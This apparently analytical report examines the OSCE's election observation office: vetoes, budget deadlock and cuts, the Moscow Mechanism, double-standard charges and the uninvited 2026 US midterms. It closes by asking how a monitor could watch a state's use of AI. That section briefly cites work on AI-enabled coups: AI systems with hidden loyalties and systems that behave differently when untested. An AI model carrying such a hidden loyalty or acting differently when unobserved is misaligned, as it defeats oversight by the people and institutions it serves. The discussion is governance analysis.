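| Heads of ODIHR and three other bodies | Every three years | The posts fall vacant |
| Chair | Every year | The OSCE has no political leadership |
| Mandates of field missions | Whenever a mandate runs out | The mission closes |
| Annual human-rights meeting | Every year | The meeting does not take place |

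A veto does the most damage when an earlier decision is about to lapse. ODIHR's mandate dates from the early 1990s and has no end date, so the consensus rule protects it. A state that wanted to abolish ODIHR would need every other state to agree. Russia needed the same agreement in 2021, when it wanted the states to approve a common observation method.

Field missions, the OSCE's long-term offices or monitoring teams in particular countries, have no such protection. In 2022, weeks after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to extend the mandate of the OSCE's monitoring mission there, and the mission closed. Russia had also blocked the 2021 human-rights meeting in Warsaw, where activists can question governments directly. The next year Poland, as chair, called a conference there on its own authority. This gave activists a forum again, but a government can more easily ignore a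 meeting it never agreed to.

### The empty posts of 2020

On 18 July 2020 the terms of the OSCE's four most senior officials expired: the secretary general, the director of ODIHR, the representative on freedom of the media and the high commissioner on national minorities. A second three-year term is normally a formality, according to the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein in *OSCE Faces Unprecedented Leadership Vacuum* (2020).

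Azerbaijan objected first. On 11 June it sent a note opposing a new term for Harlem Désir, the media representative, and accused him of "excessive criticism" of its record on media freedom (Turan, *Dysfunctional conflict launched by Azerbaijan decapitates the OSCE*, 2020). Tajikistan also opposed Désir. Then Tajikistan and Turkey opposed a second term for ODIHR's director, Ingibjörg Sólrún Gísladóttir, complaining that ODIHR had let members of criminal groups and terrorists register for its human-rights meetings. The OSCE has no fixed criteria for admitting non-governmental groups and prefers to let many in, so that activists can be heard. Tajikistan may have had another motive, since RFE/RL noted that it had an election coming that ODIHR was almost certain to criticise.

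Three governments had objected to two officials, Désir and Gísladóttir, but the OSCE lost all four officials it had appointed together in 2017. The states had filled the posts as a package that balanced regions and political interests. A package can make agreement easier because each government gets something it wants, but one veto can undo the whole deal. When Désir and Gísladóttir lost their posts, France, Canada, Norway, Iceland and Armenia refused to extend the other two. Albania, which held the chair, proposed keeping all four until December and then tried to extend them one by one, but both attempts failed.

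Albania then covered the vacancies as far as it could. In a letter to the states (OSCE, 2020), it authorised an acting secretary general and backed ODIHR's first deputy director, Katarzyna Gardapkhadze, in carrying out the office's full mandate. It promised only "routine functions" for the offices of the media representative and the high commissioner. Those two jobs depend on one person's public statements or private diplomacy, and neither office had a real deputy.

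ODIHR coped better, observing elections in Georgia, Moldova, Ukraine and the United States while it had no director. The OSCE's participating states were due to appoint four new leaders that December, according to EUobserver's *The under-reported power struggle at the top of the OSCE*.

The longer-term damage is harder to measure. The leaders of the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly said that governments were using the institutions' willingness to criticise them as a reason to block the institutions' work. Future directors know that they will need the approval of every government they criticised in their first term to get a second, which could make them cautious. Similar caution could help explain why Mochtak and colleagues found that reports on Russia and its allies were slightly milder, although nearly all of those reports predate the vetoes of 2020.

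### Five years without a budget

The states approved a budget of €138.2 million for 2021. For more than four years after that, they could not agree on another, so the organisation paid its bills in monthly instalments of a twelfth of the 2021 total, or about €11.5 million, which officials call provisional twelfths.

Several governments used their vetoes for different reasons, so satisfying one would not have ended the deadlock. According to Liechtenstein (2026), in *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock*, Russia objected mainly to ODIHR's activities, while Armenia and Azerbaijan objected to the OSCE's work on their conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh. The two countries signed a peace deal in August 2025 and the OSCE closed its mediation bodies for the conflict, which removed their main reason to object.

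The frozen payments bought less as prices rose. Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026) describes a significant loss of purchasing power that affected long-term planning, field missions and computer systems. The table below uses an illustrative inflation rate of 4 percent a year.

| Year | Budget | Value in 2021 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €138.2 million | €138.2 million |
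| 2025 | €138.2 million, paid monthly | €118.1 million |
| 2026 | €123.1 million | €101.2 million |
| 2027 | €123.2 million | €97.4 million |

With these assumptions, the OSCE can buy 30 percent less in 2027 than in 2021, although its budget in euros has fallen by only 11 percent. By 2026 inflation had reduced its purchasing power about twice as much as the cut that ended the deadlock did. A state can therefore weaken the OSCE by withholding agreement for long enough, without proposing a cut.

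### The American demand and the settlement

At the foreign ministers' meeting in Vienna in December 2025, the US State Department official Brendan Hanrahan demanded that the OSCE cut its annual budget by at least €15 million by December 2026. Otherwise, Washington would reconsider its membership, according to *Ministerial Council lays bare the OSCE’s mounting challenges and struggle for relevance* (Liechtenstein, 2025).

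Hanrahan also wanted changes to the OSCE's work. According to Avaz, a Bosnian newspaper, he said that monitoring borders or elections can be effective only with the full co-operation of the states involved. In practice, ODIHR does need visas and access to polling stations. But making full co-operation a principle would favour governments such as Russia's, which could withhold it and then argue that observation was pointless.

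On 19 March the states adopted a 2026 budget of €123.1 million. This was a cut of €15.1 million, almost exactly what Washington had asked for, and it came nine months before Washington's deadline. The OSCE announced that more than 100 of its roughly 2,000 staff would have to leave.

The Italian Delegation to the OSCE's *OSCE 2026 Unified Budget approved* (2026) reports an 8.1 percent cut to the autonomous institutions, which include ODIHR. The main part of the Secretariat in Vienna lost 9.1 percent, and field missions in the Balkans, Moldova and Central Asia lost between 8 and 8.9 percent. These cuts are all smaller than the overall cut of 10.9 percent, so other parts of the budget must have shrunk more. The negotiators seem to have protected ODIHR somewhat, but its cut came on top of five years of inflation.

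Negotiations for 2027 went faster. In October 2026 a British diplomat argued for raising the budget in line with inflation because another real-terms cut could affect the OSCE's field work, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Presentation of the 2027 Unified Budget Proposal*. On 27 November the states instead agreed to a temporary pay freeze and a budget of €123.2 million, 0.1 percent more than in 2026.

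Dmitry Polyansky, Russia's ambassador to the OSCE, wrote that his government joined the consensus on the 2027 budget because the drafters took its comments into account. TASS's *OSCE Permanent Council adopts 2027 budget* (2026) reports his claim that spending on the "humanitarian institutions" would stay at the 2026 level. Polyansky had reason to present the outcome as a success, but the small increase in the total budget is consistent with his claim. If he is right, Russia secured another fall in ODIHR's purchasing power in return for not using its veto.

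### What the shortage did to observation

ODIHR still sent or planned large missions in 2026, including those to Hungary and Armenia. In July the OSCE's advisers recommended a full mission to Serbia, with 32 long-term and 300 short-term observers, because politics there had become so polarised. ODIHR still had to carry out this recommendation, but the advisers were evidently not planning for a smaller organisation.

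Observer numbers are a poor measure of the shortage because other states pay for most of the observers. The OSCE's common budget, the Unified Budget, pays for the permanent staff who plan missions, analyse laws and help governments follow up on recommendations. If money runs short, ODIHR can still send a large mission but have fewer people to prepare it or to check later what the government did with the report. No published figures separate these effects, so this part of the damage is inferred from how ODIHR pays for its work.

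Ignazio Cassis, the Swiss chair, said that without a budget the OSCE could no longer guarantee election observation. He was defending a compromise at the time, so he had an interest in stressing the danger. But the shortage has also given governments that would rather not host observers an argument for refusing them. Truthout's *Trump Blocks International Board From Conducting Oversight of Midterm Elections* reports that the State Department, which had demanded the cuts, declined to invite observers to the 2026 midterm elections and said ODIHR should spend its "limited resources" elsewhere.

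A state can also deprive the OSCE of money without a veto, by not paying its share of the budget. Ukraine's mission in Vienna, quoted by LB.ua (2026), put Russia's arrears at almost €22 million at the end of 2025, about a sixth of that year's budget. Ukraine is at war with Russia and is not a neutral source, but the figure is specific enough to check against the OSCE's accounts.

### Who will chair in 2027?

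In early December 2026 the states had not agreed on a chair for 2027. Russia routinely blocks candidates from NATO countries, Turkey blocks Cyprus and the European Union blocks Georgia, according to ABC Color's *La OSCE abre su consejo ministerial con dudas* (2026). Switzerland proposed that Azerbaijan chair in 2027, followed by Norway, Austria and Armenia, but Russia did not fully support the package.

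ODIHR needs the chair mostly when something else goes wrong. In 2020 Albania, as chair, authorised the acting officials. If ODIHR's director left in a year without a chair, nobody would clearly have the authority to do the same. According to Report, Cassis told reporters that the OSCE would have to enter "a sort of transitional operating mode".

Azerbaijan's candidacy has a different problem, which is its human-rights record. Dave Elseroad of the Human Rights House Foundation argued in The Straits Times' *OSCE meets in Switzerland with future clouded by Ukraine war deadlock* (2026) that this record made the country unsuitable. If chosen, the government that imprisoned Anar Mammadli would speak for the organisation that sends observers to its elections. It would help decide what the states discuss in Vienna, though it could not rewrite ODIHR's reports. Azerbaijan rejects criticism of its record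 as interference.

### Paying for the work outside the budget

States that support ODIHR can give it money directly, and one state's objection cannot stop them. Such donations already pay for all the OSCE's projects in Ukraine, at about €10 million a year by the Ukrainian mission's count. In 2025 the OSCE set up a Helsinki+50 Fund, and 18 countries had pledged more than €17 million by December, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Ministerial Council in Vienna* (2025).

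That is slightly more than one year of the cut the United States demanded, and a pledge may not be repeated. Donors also tend to choose what they pay for, so an election that interests them will attract money more easily than a review of election law in a country they rarely think about. For this reason Kantaria (2026), in *Consensus or Collapse?*, a policy brief for the Stimson Center, recommends larger voluntary contributions that donors do not earmark. Even unearmarked money has a political drawback, because an incumbent can say that his foreign rivals are paying the people who judge him. That accusation is weaker when the money comes from the common budget, because his own government pays into it too.

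States can also send observers at their own expense, which a veto cannot prevent, and ODIHR's missions already rely on this. But rich states can afford to send more observers than poor ones, which makes it harder to keep the mix of nationalities that helps ODIHR answer accusations of bias. Kantaria recommends more schemes for lending staff to the OSCE, partly to improve this mix. Lent observers also can't replace the permanent experts who design the forms and write the report.

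### The Moscow Mechanism

In 1991 the states agreed on the Moscow Mechanism, which lets a group of them send independent experts to investigate human-rights violations in another state without consensus. Benedek (2025) explains in *The Moscow Mechanism of the OSCE* that no state can block the procedure at any point. Benedek, an Austrian law professor, wrote several of the reports, so he knows the procedure well but also has a stake in its reputation.

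A state can invite experts to look at its own laws, as Estonia did in 1992 over citizenship. If the state under suspicion does not co-operate, the procedure works as follows:

1. One state, with the support of at least five others, requests an investigation. They normally first put written questions to the government concerned, which has ten days to answer. If they see a "particularly serious threat" to human-rights commitments, one state with nine supporters can skip the questions.
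2. The requesting states choose an expert from a list that ODIHR keeps. The accused state can choose a second within six days, and these two agree on a third. None of them may be a national of either side.
3. If the accused state does not choose anyone, the first expert works alone.
4. The experts have two weeks to deliver a report. The accused government then has two weeks to comment.
5. The Permanent Council discusses the report. It doesn't vote, and the OSCE generally publishes the text straight afterwards.

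The requesting states pay for the experts, so the Moscow Mechanism can also operate when OSCE states cannot agree on a budget. In September 2020, when ODIHR had no director and Belarus had not invited it to observe the August presidential election, 17 states used the mechanism to investigate violations connected with that election. An expert could collect testimony about arrests and beatings afterwards, but could not observe the vote count, which had already taken place without ODIHR observers.

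ODIHR's *Human dimension mechanism* lists 17 uses of the procedure. Ten date from 2018 or later, and five concern Russia's war against Ukraine. The reports can have effects outside the OSCE. In 1993 a mission of experts proposed a war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the proposal contributed to the UN Security Council's decision to create one.

The main weakness is that the accused state can refuse to let experts in. A mission failed in 1993 because Yugoslavia would not co-operate. Turkmenistan, Belarus and Russia refused later experts, who had to write their reports from outside. Russia and Belarus call the mechanism outdated, although ODIHR's list includes a Russian attempt to use it in 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. When the accused state does not take part, the only expert is the one its accusers chose, and two weeks is very little time for one person to examine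 a country. The government can then criticise the report as one-sided and rushed, even if its own refusal left only one expert.

Georgia, by contrast, co-operated in 2026. On 29 January, 23 states requested a report on the country's record since spring 2024. Georgia received the expert for two days in February and arranged meetings with the prime minister, several ministers and the head of the election commission. The report, published on 12 March, was more than 200 pages long and described political prisoners, repressive laws and the persecution of protesters. Georgia's ambassador then called it selective and politically biased, according to JAMnews' *Georgia’s government called the critical OSCE Moscow Mechanism report biased* (2026). He also argued that it exceeded its mandate by calling on other states and organisations to act against Georgia. Because Georgia had co-operated, he could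 complain that the expert had ignored evidence, which a government that refuses to take part can't easily do.

The mechanism also needs states that are willing to use it. The United States signed every group request from 2002 to 2024, but did not sign the July 2025 request about Ukrainian prisoners of war or the one about Georgia. France, Italy, Poland and Spain signed the request about prisoners but not the one about Georgia. The Georgia request still had 23 signatures, far above the threshold of ten. Supporters of an investigation also have to pay for it and press for results. When 41 states asked Russia in March 2024 what it had done about an earlier report, it did not reply.

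### Would majority voting be better?

Under majority voting, the states could probably have passed a budget in any of the deadlocked years and kept Gísladóttir in office. But a majority could cut ODIHR's mandate just as easily, so ODIHR would have to keep that majority's support. New commitments would also carry less authority with governments that had voted against them.

Consensus also keeps hostile governments in the organisation. Vindobona's *OSCE Ends Five-Year Budget Deadlock Under Swiss Leadership* (2026) interprets the 2026 budget as a sign that no side, including Russia, wanted to risk the end of the OSCE. Without Russia, the OSCE would lose much of its purpose as a forum for discussing the war in Ukraine. Election observers benefit less, because Russia remains a participating State but does not invite them. Russia could still invite ODIHR again, as it did in 2011, without first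 having to rejoin the OSCE.

Expelling a state that abuses its veto would be difficult because the OSCE, unlike the Council of Europe, has no provision for suspending or expelling a participating State (Vogel 2024, *Troubled Waters*). In 1992 the other states excluded Yugoslavia from their meetings by leaving its vote out of the consensus, but this would not work against Russia as long as Belarus objected. Kantaria advises against suspension and prefers more flexible procedures that would keep the organisation running during a dispute.

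The most useful change would be to the rules that apply when the states fail to agree. Monthly payments could rise with inflation, and officials could stay in post until the states chose a successor. At 4 percent inflation, the monthly payment in 2025 would have been about €13.5 million instead of €11.5 million, and a state blocking the budget would have gained much less by waiting. The states could keep consensus for new commitments, where it is most useful. But changing these rules would also require consensus, and Russia and the United States, which both got a smaller OSCE from the deadlock, would have to agree to give up that leverage.

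## Do observers apply a double standard to states east of Vienna?

Governments that ODIHR criticises have long complained that it examines elections in the former Soviet Union closely and those in the West lightly. On 3 July 2004, nine presidents made this charge in a joint declaration at a Moscow summit of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS). *Helsinki Commission Leadership Engages Heads of Nine CIS Countries* (Pryor 2004) lists them as the leaders of Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Moldova, Russia, Tajikistan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan. Azerbaijan did not sign, but it had proposed an alternative text that also accused the OSCE of double standards.

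According to RFE/RL (2004), the presidents complained that the OSCE paid "selective attention" to some states and ignored problems in others. They said the OSCE's human-rights work covered only the CIS and the former Yugoslavia, and that ODIHR's election monitoring was often "politicized" and took no account of individual countries' circumstances. RFE/RL noted that ODIHR had faulted most of the elections in all nine of their countries over the previous decade. The presidents therefore had an obvious motive for complaining, though a biased ODIHR would have produced the same record.

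The charge can hold even if those elections were bad. All the participating States made the same promises at Copenhagen, so an office that checks some of them closely and others hardly at all applies the promises unequally, even if each report is accurate. It will also find more problems where it looks harder. Suppose voting goes badly at 5 percent of polling stations in two countries. In one, observers visit about 1,400 stations, as they did in Hungary in 2026, and see problems at about 70. In the other, a few experts visit 20 stations, and the chance that they see no problems is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If ODIHR then sends another small team because the last one reported no problems, they may stay hidden for years.

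### What Russia and its allies wanted to change

All nine presidents except Moldova's signed a second document, the Astana Appeal, on 15 September 2004. The Jamestown Foundation's *OSCE Pressured by Russian-Led "Reform" Campaign*, a commentary hostile to Russia, describes the Appeal's main proposals on democracy. The second column gives their likely effect.

| Proposal | Likely effect |
|---|---|
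| New criteria for judging elections, taking account of CIS countries' proposals | Governments that ODIHR had criticised would help to rewrite its standards |
| More people from CIS countries in election observation | Missions would have a wider mix of nationalities, including more observers from undemocratic states |
| Field missions that work on social and economic projects | The missions would report less on politics |
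| Agreement of "all the concerned parties" on money from outside the common budget | A host government could block donations for work it disliked |

The request for more CIS observers was reasonable, since ODIHR relies on mixed teams to answer accusations of bias. The request for new criteria is harder to reconcile with the presidents' complaint that the OSCE treated states differently. They also wanted the organization to make more allowance for national circumstances, which would itself be a double standard if it meant easier standards for some countries.

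The leaders of the US Helsinki Commission, a federal agency made up mostly of members of Congress, wrote back to each president. They pointed out that all OSCE states, including the signatories, had agreed to the field missions, and that in 1991 the states had declared human rights a matter of legitimate concern to one another. They also said their commission had raised human-rights concerns in NATO countries 85 times since January 2003. That is a weak reply to a complaint about the OSCE, because the commission was counting its own work. Their more useful argument was that the United States would welcome observers to its own election that November.

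In 2007 Russia submitted a draft of basic principles for ODIHR observation. A Russian diplomat later complained that Western states were blocking it, according to TASS's *Diplomat criticizes ODIHR ‘double standards’ in election monitoring*. Agreed principles would have given the states, which decide by consensus, control over rules that ODIHR sets for itself. According to the Carter Center, the proposals seemed to match the limits Russia put on ODIHR's mission that year. Applying such limits everywhere would have made ODIHR treat states more equally, but would have prevented it from sending a larger mission where it expected fraud.

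### Where the observers go

In 2011 Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, complained that ODIHR sent "huge delegations" to some former Soviet states, The Moscow Times reported in *Russia Raps OSCE Election 'Double Standards'* (2011). ODIHR says it bases its decisions on need, not location, and that its advisers judge need from the concerns they hear before an election.

The table compares how many long-term and short-term observers ODIHR sent, planned or recommended, excluding its core teams. The 2020 figures are totals Lukashevich gave when defending Russia's cap on observers. The latest figure for Serbia comes from Pančevac's *Posmatračka misija OEBS-a stiže na izbore u Srbiji* (2026).

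| Election | Observers |
|---|---|
| Russia, 2021 | 500 recommended, none sent |
| Serbia, December 2026 | 328 planned |
| Armenia, June 2026 | 280 planned |
| Hungary, April 2026 | 218 |
| United States, 2020 | Fewer than 50 people in all |
| Serbia, 2020 | 7 to 10 people in all |

The four largest missions are all for countries east of Vienna, as the critics would expect. But Hungary received a full mission even though it belongs to the European Union. Serbia appears at both ends of the table, so its location cannot explain the difference between its missions. The pandemic and Serbia's growing polarisation explain it better.

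Observer coverage is much thinner in the United States than in Hungary, where ODIHR had about one observer for every 37,000 voters. More than 61 million Americans voted early in the 2026 midterm elections, according to NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026). Fifty observers would have meant one for every 1.2 million of those early voters, before counting election-day voters. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly also sends observers, but the roughly 71 members of parliament it announced for the 2018 midterms are still very few for a country of this size.

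ODIHR's method has a weakness, because asking people about their worries measures their trust in an election as well as its quality. If voters trust a badly run count, ODIHR will probably send a small team. This matters less where opposition parties, courts and journalists also check the count, as they do in most western countries. Conversely, baseless claims of fraud can reduce trust and strengthen the case for a larger mission.

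Unequal missions would matter most if they led to unfair assessments. The statistical comparison of ODIHR's reports with expert ratings found no sign that reports on Russia and its allies were too harsh.

### What observers tell western governments

Russia has also accused the OSCE of criticising failings east of Vienna while keeping quiet about similar ones in the West, as RFE/RL reported in 2004. But the OSCE's reports on the United States do criticise failings there. In 2022 Margareta Cederfelt, who led the OSCE's short-term observers in the country, praised a "professionally run process" but said that gerrymandering let politicians choose their voters. ODIHR published her criticism, which also covered the influence of money and the harassment of election officials after baseless claims of fraud. The observers worked with reduced capacity that year, according to JURIST's *International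 elections observer expresses concerns in US midterm election report* (2022).

Their recommendations have had limited effect. The Fulcrum's *The new fight over election observation* (2026) describes American progress, for example on financial disclosure, as "piecemeal". At an earlier midterm election, Isabel Santos of the Parliamentary Assembly called the sums spent on campaigns "truly staggering", in a statement that ODIHR helped to publicise. Hungary's previous government also left most of ODIHR's recommendations unaddressed. Two countries are too few to estimate a rate for the West as a whole, but they show that members of western alliances do not always act on the advice. Governments east of Vienna can fairly resent western pressure to carry out recommendations that western governments neglect at home.

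Observers' access in the United States is also incomplete. The federal government issues the invitation, but each state decides whether foreign observers may enter its polling stations, according to Hindustan Times' *US joins Russia, Belarus; Trump administration refuses international election observers for midterms*. In 2016 the Russian newspaper Izvestia reported that American authorities had refused to let Russian diplomats and observers inspect polling stations. The State Department replied that it had invited Russia to join the OSCE's mission for long-term and short-term observation, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia lying about US election inspection ban* (2016). In the mission, the Russians would have followed the same rules as the other observers, whereas diplomats visiting on their own could have announced whatever their government liked.

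### No invitation for the 2026 midterms

The OSCE observed 12 federal elections in the United States between 2002 and 2024, six of them midterms. Presidents of both parties invited it, including Donald Trump in 2018. Many of the missions were small, particularly from 2014, but the unbroken record gave ODIHR a good reply to the charge of double standards. In 2024 the United States cited that record when it criticised Russia for refusing to co-operate with the OSCE.

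In *These international observers have monitored US elections for decades*, Cohen (2026) reported on 16 September 2026 that the OSCE had received no invitation to observe the midterms of 3 November. ODIHR told him that it could not start planning because it sends a needs assessment mission only after an invitation arrives. A week later, ODIHR stopped waiting and issued a joint statement with the Parliamentary Assembly, calling the decision not to invite observers "regrettable" and "not in line" with the Copenhagen commitments (ODIHR, 2026). Telalian, ODIHR's director, said that observation "is not a judgment on a country or its institutions". Her wording is understandable from an office that hopes to return, but it is hard to reconcile with ODIHR's reports, which assess whether a state met its commitments.

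A State Department official said that the OSCE should "focus its limited resources on elections where it can have the greatest ...". This resembles ODIHR's own argument that it should allocate observers according to need. But ODIHR normally decides how much observation an election needs after talking to all sides, and here the incumbent government decided alone. Lack of money is also a poor excuse from a government that had demanded cuts to the OSCE's budget. ODIHR could have sent a small team, as it had done before.

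By ODIHR's criteria, the case for observing the United States had probably strengthened. The president was claiming without evidence that noncitizens had influenced American elections, and his opponents feared that he would interfere in the midterms. The Justice Department planned to send about 1,000 monitors to polling places. Human Rights Watch (2026) feared that they would deter some people from voting, because the department presented the effort as a way to stop ineligible voters. Mark Gordon, the Republican governor of Wyoming, had complained about the "aggressive" behaviour of some of its monitors during the primaries.

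The White House gave a different explanation in October. *White House defends excluding OSCE observers at U.S. midterms* (Heilprin, 2026) quotes White House spokesperson Lauren Bis: "American elections will be administered, participated in, and observed by American citizens." This argument would apply even if the OSCE had plenty of money. It is close to the presidents' 2004 complaint about interference in internal affairs, which the leaders of the Helsinki Commission had rejected, arguing that the states had settled the matter in 1991.

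Fredy Gsteiger, diplomatic correspondent of the Swiss broadcaster SRF, offered another reason in Swissinfo's *What's behind the US decision not to invite OSCE election observers* (2026). He said that the United States had spent months behind the scenes trying to persuade the OSCE to withdraw its report on the 2020 election, which Trump claims to have won. Gsteiger named no source for this. It would fit Trump's view of that election, but the report does not appear in either government explanation. Gsteiger also thought that a favourable report in 2026 would have made it harder for Republicans to dispute a defeat.

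Philippe Bolopion, the head of Human Rights Watch, accused the administration of "mimicking" the governments that Washington used to criticise. Janez Lenarčič, the former ODIHR director, made a similar comparison with Putin's Russia in Delo's *Volitve brez nadzora*. Neither country sent an invitation, so the comparison is accurate on that point. But Russia had also shut down its independent election observers, while American parties, journalists and civil society groups could still watch the vote.

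Washington had also become less interested in judging other countries' elections. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American embassies to comment on foreign elections only when there was a compelling national interest, and to focus on congratulating the winner, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Administration Tells Embassies to Rein in Criticism of Foreign Elections*. Hyde expected governments that cheat to stop inviting observers once powerful states no longer rewarded democracy. The United States, one of the states that had supplied those rewards, also stopped inviting observers. Kelley told Cohen that an invitation would have surprised her more, given the administration's attitude to international organisations, and that the lack of one sent no new signal.

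### After the vote

The fears about election day mostly did not come true. NPR reported no widespread disruption and no federal interference at the polls by that evening, although New Mexico received complaints that Justice Department monitors had questioned voters in one county. As it became clear that his party would lose both houses of Congress, Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results.

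American institutions did much of the checking. Courts blocked several of the administration's measures, and the Supreme Court refused to make California set aside thousands of ballots, according to The Korea Times' *US Election Day arrives after surge in early voting* (2026). Democrats and their allies organised a monitoring effort even larger than the Justice Department's. This supports the State Department's claim that observers could do more good elsewhere. But the administration withheld the invitation before anyone knew who would win or whether the president would accept defeat. If he had rejected the results, Americans would have heard from two large groups of monitors with opposite interests and had no ODIHR report to compare their accounts with.

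A calm election day is also weak evidence of what happened in the months before it. In September the Supreme Court let the government use a federal immigration database to check voters' citizenship. Human Rights Watch warned that the database had already wrongly flagged naturalised citizens, who then had to produce extra proof of citizenship to vote. People who gave up at that stage would not appear in news reports about queues and broken ballot scanners. ODIHR said it would have examined changes to the election rules since 2024, and a small team could have done that without visiting many polling stations.

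### What equal treatment would cost

ODIHR could answer its critics by sending missions of the same size everywhere, but most would be too small to be useful. If the OSCE's states held 28 national elections a year and ODIHR could find 1,400 observers, each election would get 50, the number Russia offered to admit in 2021. That is too few to measure fraud in a large country and more than many well-run elections need.

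Assessing every election before deciding on a mission would take much less staff time than sending a mission to each one. Hungary's needs assessment took three advisers five days, or 15 working days. At that rate, 28 elections would need 420 working days, compared with the roughly 675 days that the core team of 15 experts spent in Hungary alone between the opening of the mission and the vote. ODIHR already assesses elections to which governments invite it, so applying the same first step to every state would add little work. The main obstacle is that the governments most likely to object can still withhold the invitation.

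Sending large missions only where people expect trouble saves money. Even when the choices are sound, though, it helps a criticised government change the subject and leaves ODIHR with little to compare its findings with. In Hungary, observers found that at 12 percent of polling stations, some voters did not mark their ballots in secret. To judge whether that is unusual, ODIHR would need to know how often it happens in France or Canada, but its teams there are too small to produce a reliable figure.

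ODIHR could fill this gap by sending one full mission a year to a country chosen at random from those where it sees no need for one. If the observers found few problems, ODIHR would have much better evidence that it chooses countries based on need. If they found many, its advisers would know that their assessments were missing something. Each mission would use about 200 observers who might otherwise have gone to an election where people were worried about fraud, and the chosen government would still have to agree to host it.

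## Where does the comparison with monitoring a state's AI break down?

ODIHR can plan a mission to any OSCE state because each one announces the dates of its elections, and millions of people take part in them. A ministry that started using AI against the government's opponents would not announce it, and only a handful of officials might ever know.

### What a monitor would have to detect

Governments depend on the people who carry out their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could weaken people's control over their own institutions, describes two ways this restrains a government. Security forces may overthrow a government that harms the population too badly, or stand aside while others do, and individual officers can refuse orders. According to the paper, AI could weaken both restraints by automating much of the security forces' work, and a state that could predict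 unrest might stop it before protesters put any pressure on the government.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe more direct dangers in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Leaders could give government or military work to AI systems that obey them personally. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system that other people then adopt. A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself. To detect these dangers, a monitor would have to know who instructs a system, how the system behaves when nobody is testing it, and who has access to it.

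Replacing officers with software also removes witnesses. Suppose police want to name 20,000 people in footage of an opposition rally, and an officer needs ten minutes to identify one face by hand. The work takes about 3,300 hours, or a month for 20 officers. If each officer has a 5 percent chance of telling a journalist or a lawyer about it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. With face-recognition software, two officers might finish overnight, and the chance of a leak would fall to about 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but having fewer witnesses would make any monitor's work harder. In Hungary, for example, ODIHR learned about pressure on poor voters because people were willing to talk.

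### An interior ministry's cameras, stage by stage

An interior ministry might switch its face-recognition cameras from looking for missing children to looking for people who attended an opposition rally. The table shows what would happen if a body like ODIHR tried to observe this the way it observes an election.

| Stage of an election mission | Does it work here? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | No | No commitment obliges the ministry to invite anyone |
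| Needs assessment mission | Partly | Lawyers and opposition parties can describe their suspicions, and officials will talk about missing children |
| Long-term observers | Partly | They can meet people whom police questioned after the rally |
| Short-term observers | No | The ministry decides what is on the screen during a visit |
| Checking the count | No | Only the ministry holds the record of searches |
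| Statement the next day | No | There is no election day and there are no percentages to report |
| Recommendations | Yes | The law on face recognition is public, and the monitor can propose limits |

Long-term observers would probably have the best chance of detecting police use of AI to identify protesters. Suppose they interview 200 people who attended a rally and find that police later questioned 60 of them, compared with four of 200 similar people who stayed at home. This would be strong evidence that the police were targeting protesters, but it would not show whether they had found them with AI or with an informer, phone records or pictures on social media. ODIHR also sends monitors to demonstrations, but they could only note where the cameras were.

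Visiting the control room of a state's AI would achieve much less than observing an election, because inspectors would not know in advance when to come, as election observers do. If officials use the AI to search for protesters on three days a year and inspectors come on five random days, the chance that any of the days coincide is about 4 percent. A monitor with a permanent office in the ministry would have better odds, unless officials ran the searches from another building.

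### Which rules would it apply?

ODIHR judges elections against promises states made in advance. The OSCE's participating States have no comparable list of promises about how a government may use AI on its own people, such as how long police may store images of faces or who must approve a watch list. Standards for technology came late even to elections. Estonia has let citizens vote online since 2005. But the organisations behind the Declaration of Principles wrote common principles for observing digital election technology only in 2022, according to EODS (2025), a project that supports the European Union's election observers.

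A monitor could still apply general human-rights law. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (July 2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated a man's rights to privacy and free expression. He had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester, and police identified and arrested him within days. He could not prove that they had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it. The judges accepted that they had, partly because nothing else explained how quickly the police found him.

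Standards for a state's use of AI exist, but they are easier to apply after someone has been harmed. An election observer who sees an unsealed ballot box can report a breach even if nobody has stuffed it, because electoral law requires the seal. If a ministry has built a system that could identify every protester but has not yet used it that way, the monitor has no equally clear rule to cite.

### Voting software

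ODIHR has some experience of judging computer systems. Almost all participating States use some digital technology in their elections, and ODIHR's *Handbook for the Observation of Information and Communication Technologies (ICT) in Elections* (2024) explains how observers should assess it. Observers examine whether a competent and independent body has certified the equipment, but do not test or certify it themselves. They also examine whether the source code is public, whether the supplier has links to a political party, and whether voters can check a paper record. They ask whether parties and citizen observers have used the access they were entitled to, because these groups may have been allowed to inspect a system without doing so.

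Much of the testing and certification takes place before a mission arrives, so observers rely heavily on documents and interviews. ODIHR tells them not to sign any non-disclosure agreement to see documents or processes, because this could compromise their ability to report independently. The rule makes sense for elections, which belong to the public. But a ministry would be unlikely to open a classified system to outsiders who had not promised secrecy, and observers who made that promise could not publish what they saw.

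Estonia shows how hard election observation is even when a government co-operates. ODIHR has published five reports on the country's internet voting since 2007, with 41 recommendations. Willemson (2025) criticises several of them in *Recommendations to OSCE/ODIHR (on how to give better recommendations for Internet voting)*. In 2007 and 2011, ODIHR wanted Estonia to consider not recording the time of each vote, because anyone with the log could see whether a voter had voted again. But Estonia lets people replace their online vote in case someone pressured them, and officials need the times to know which vote to count. The law on digital signatures also required the times to be recorded. Willemson also complains that ODIHR encouraged "end-to-end" verification without defining how much would be enough.

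Willemson has reason to defend the system because he works for Cybernetica, which helped develop Estonia's internet voting, but his point about the recorded times is still convincing. ODIHR's advice also had some effect. Estonia introduced a way for voters to check that their votes had been recorded correctly, then in 2017 a way to check the count. In 2023 ODIHR proposed an audit step, which Estonia added in time for the 2024 European election.

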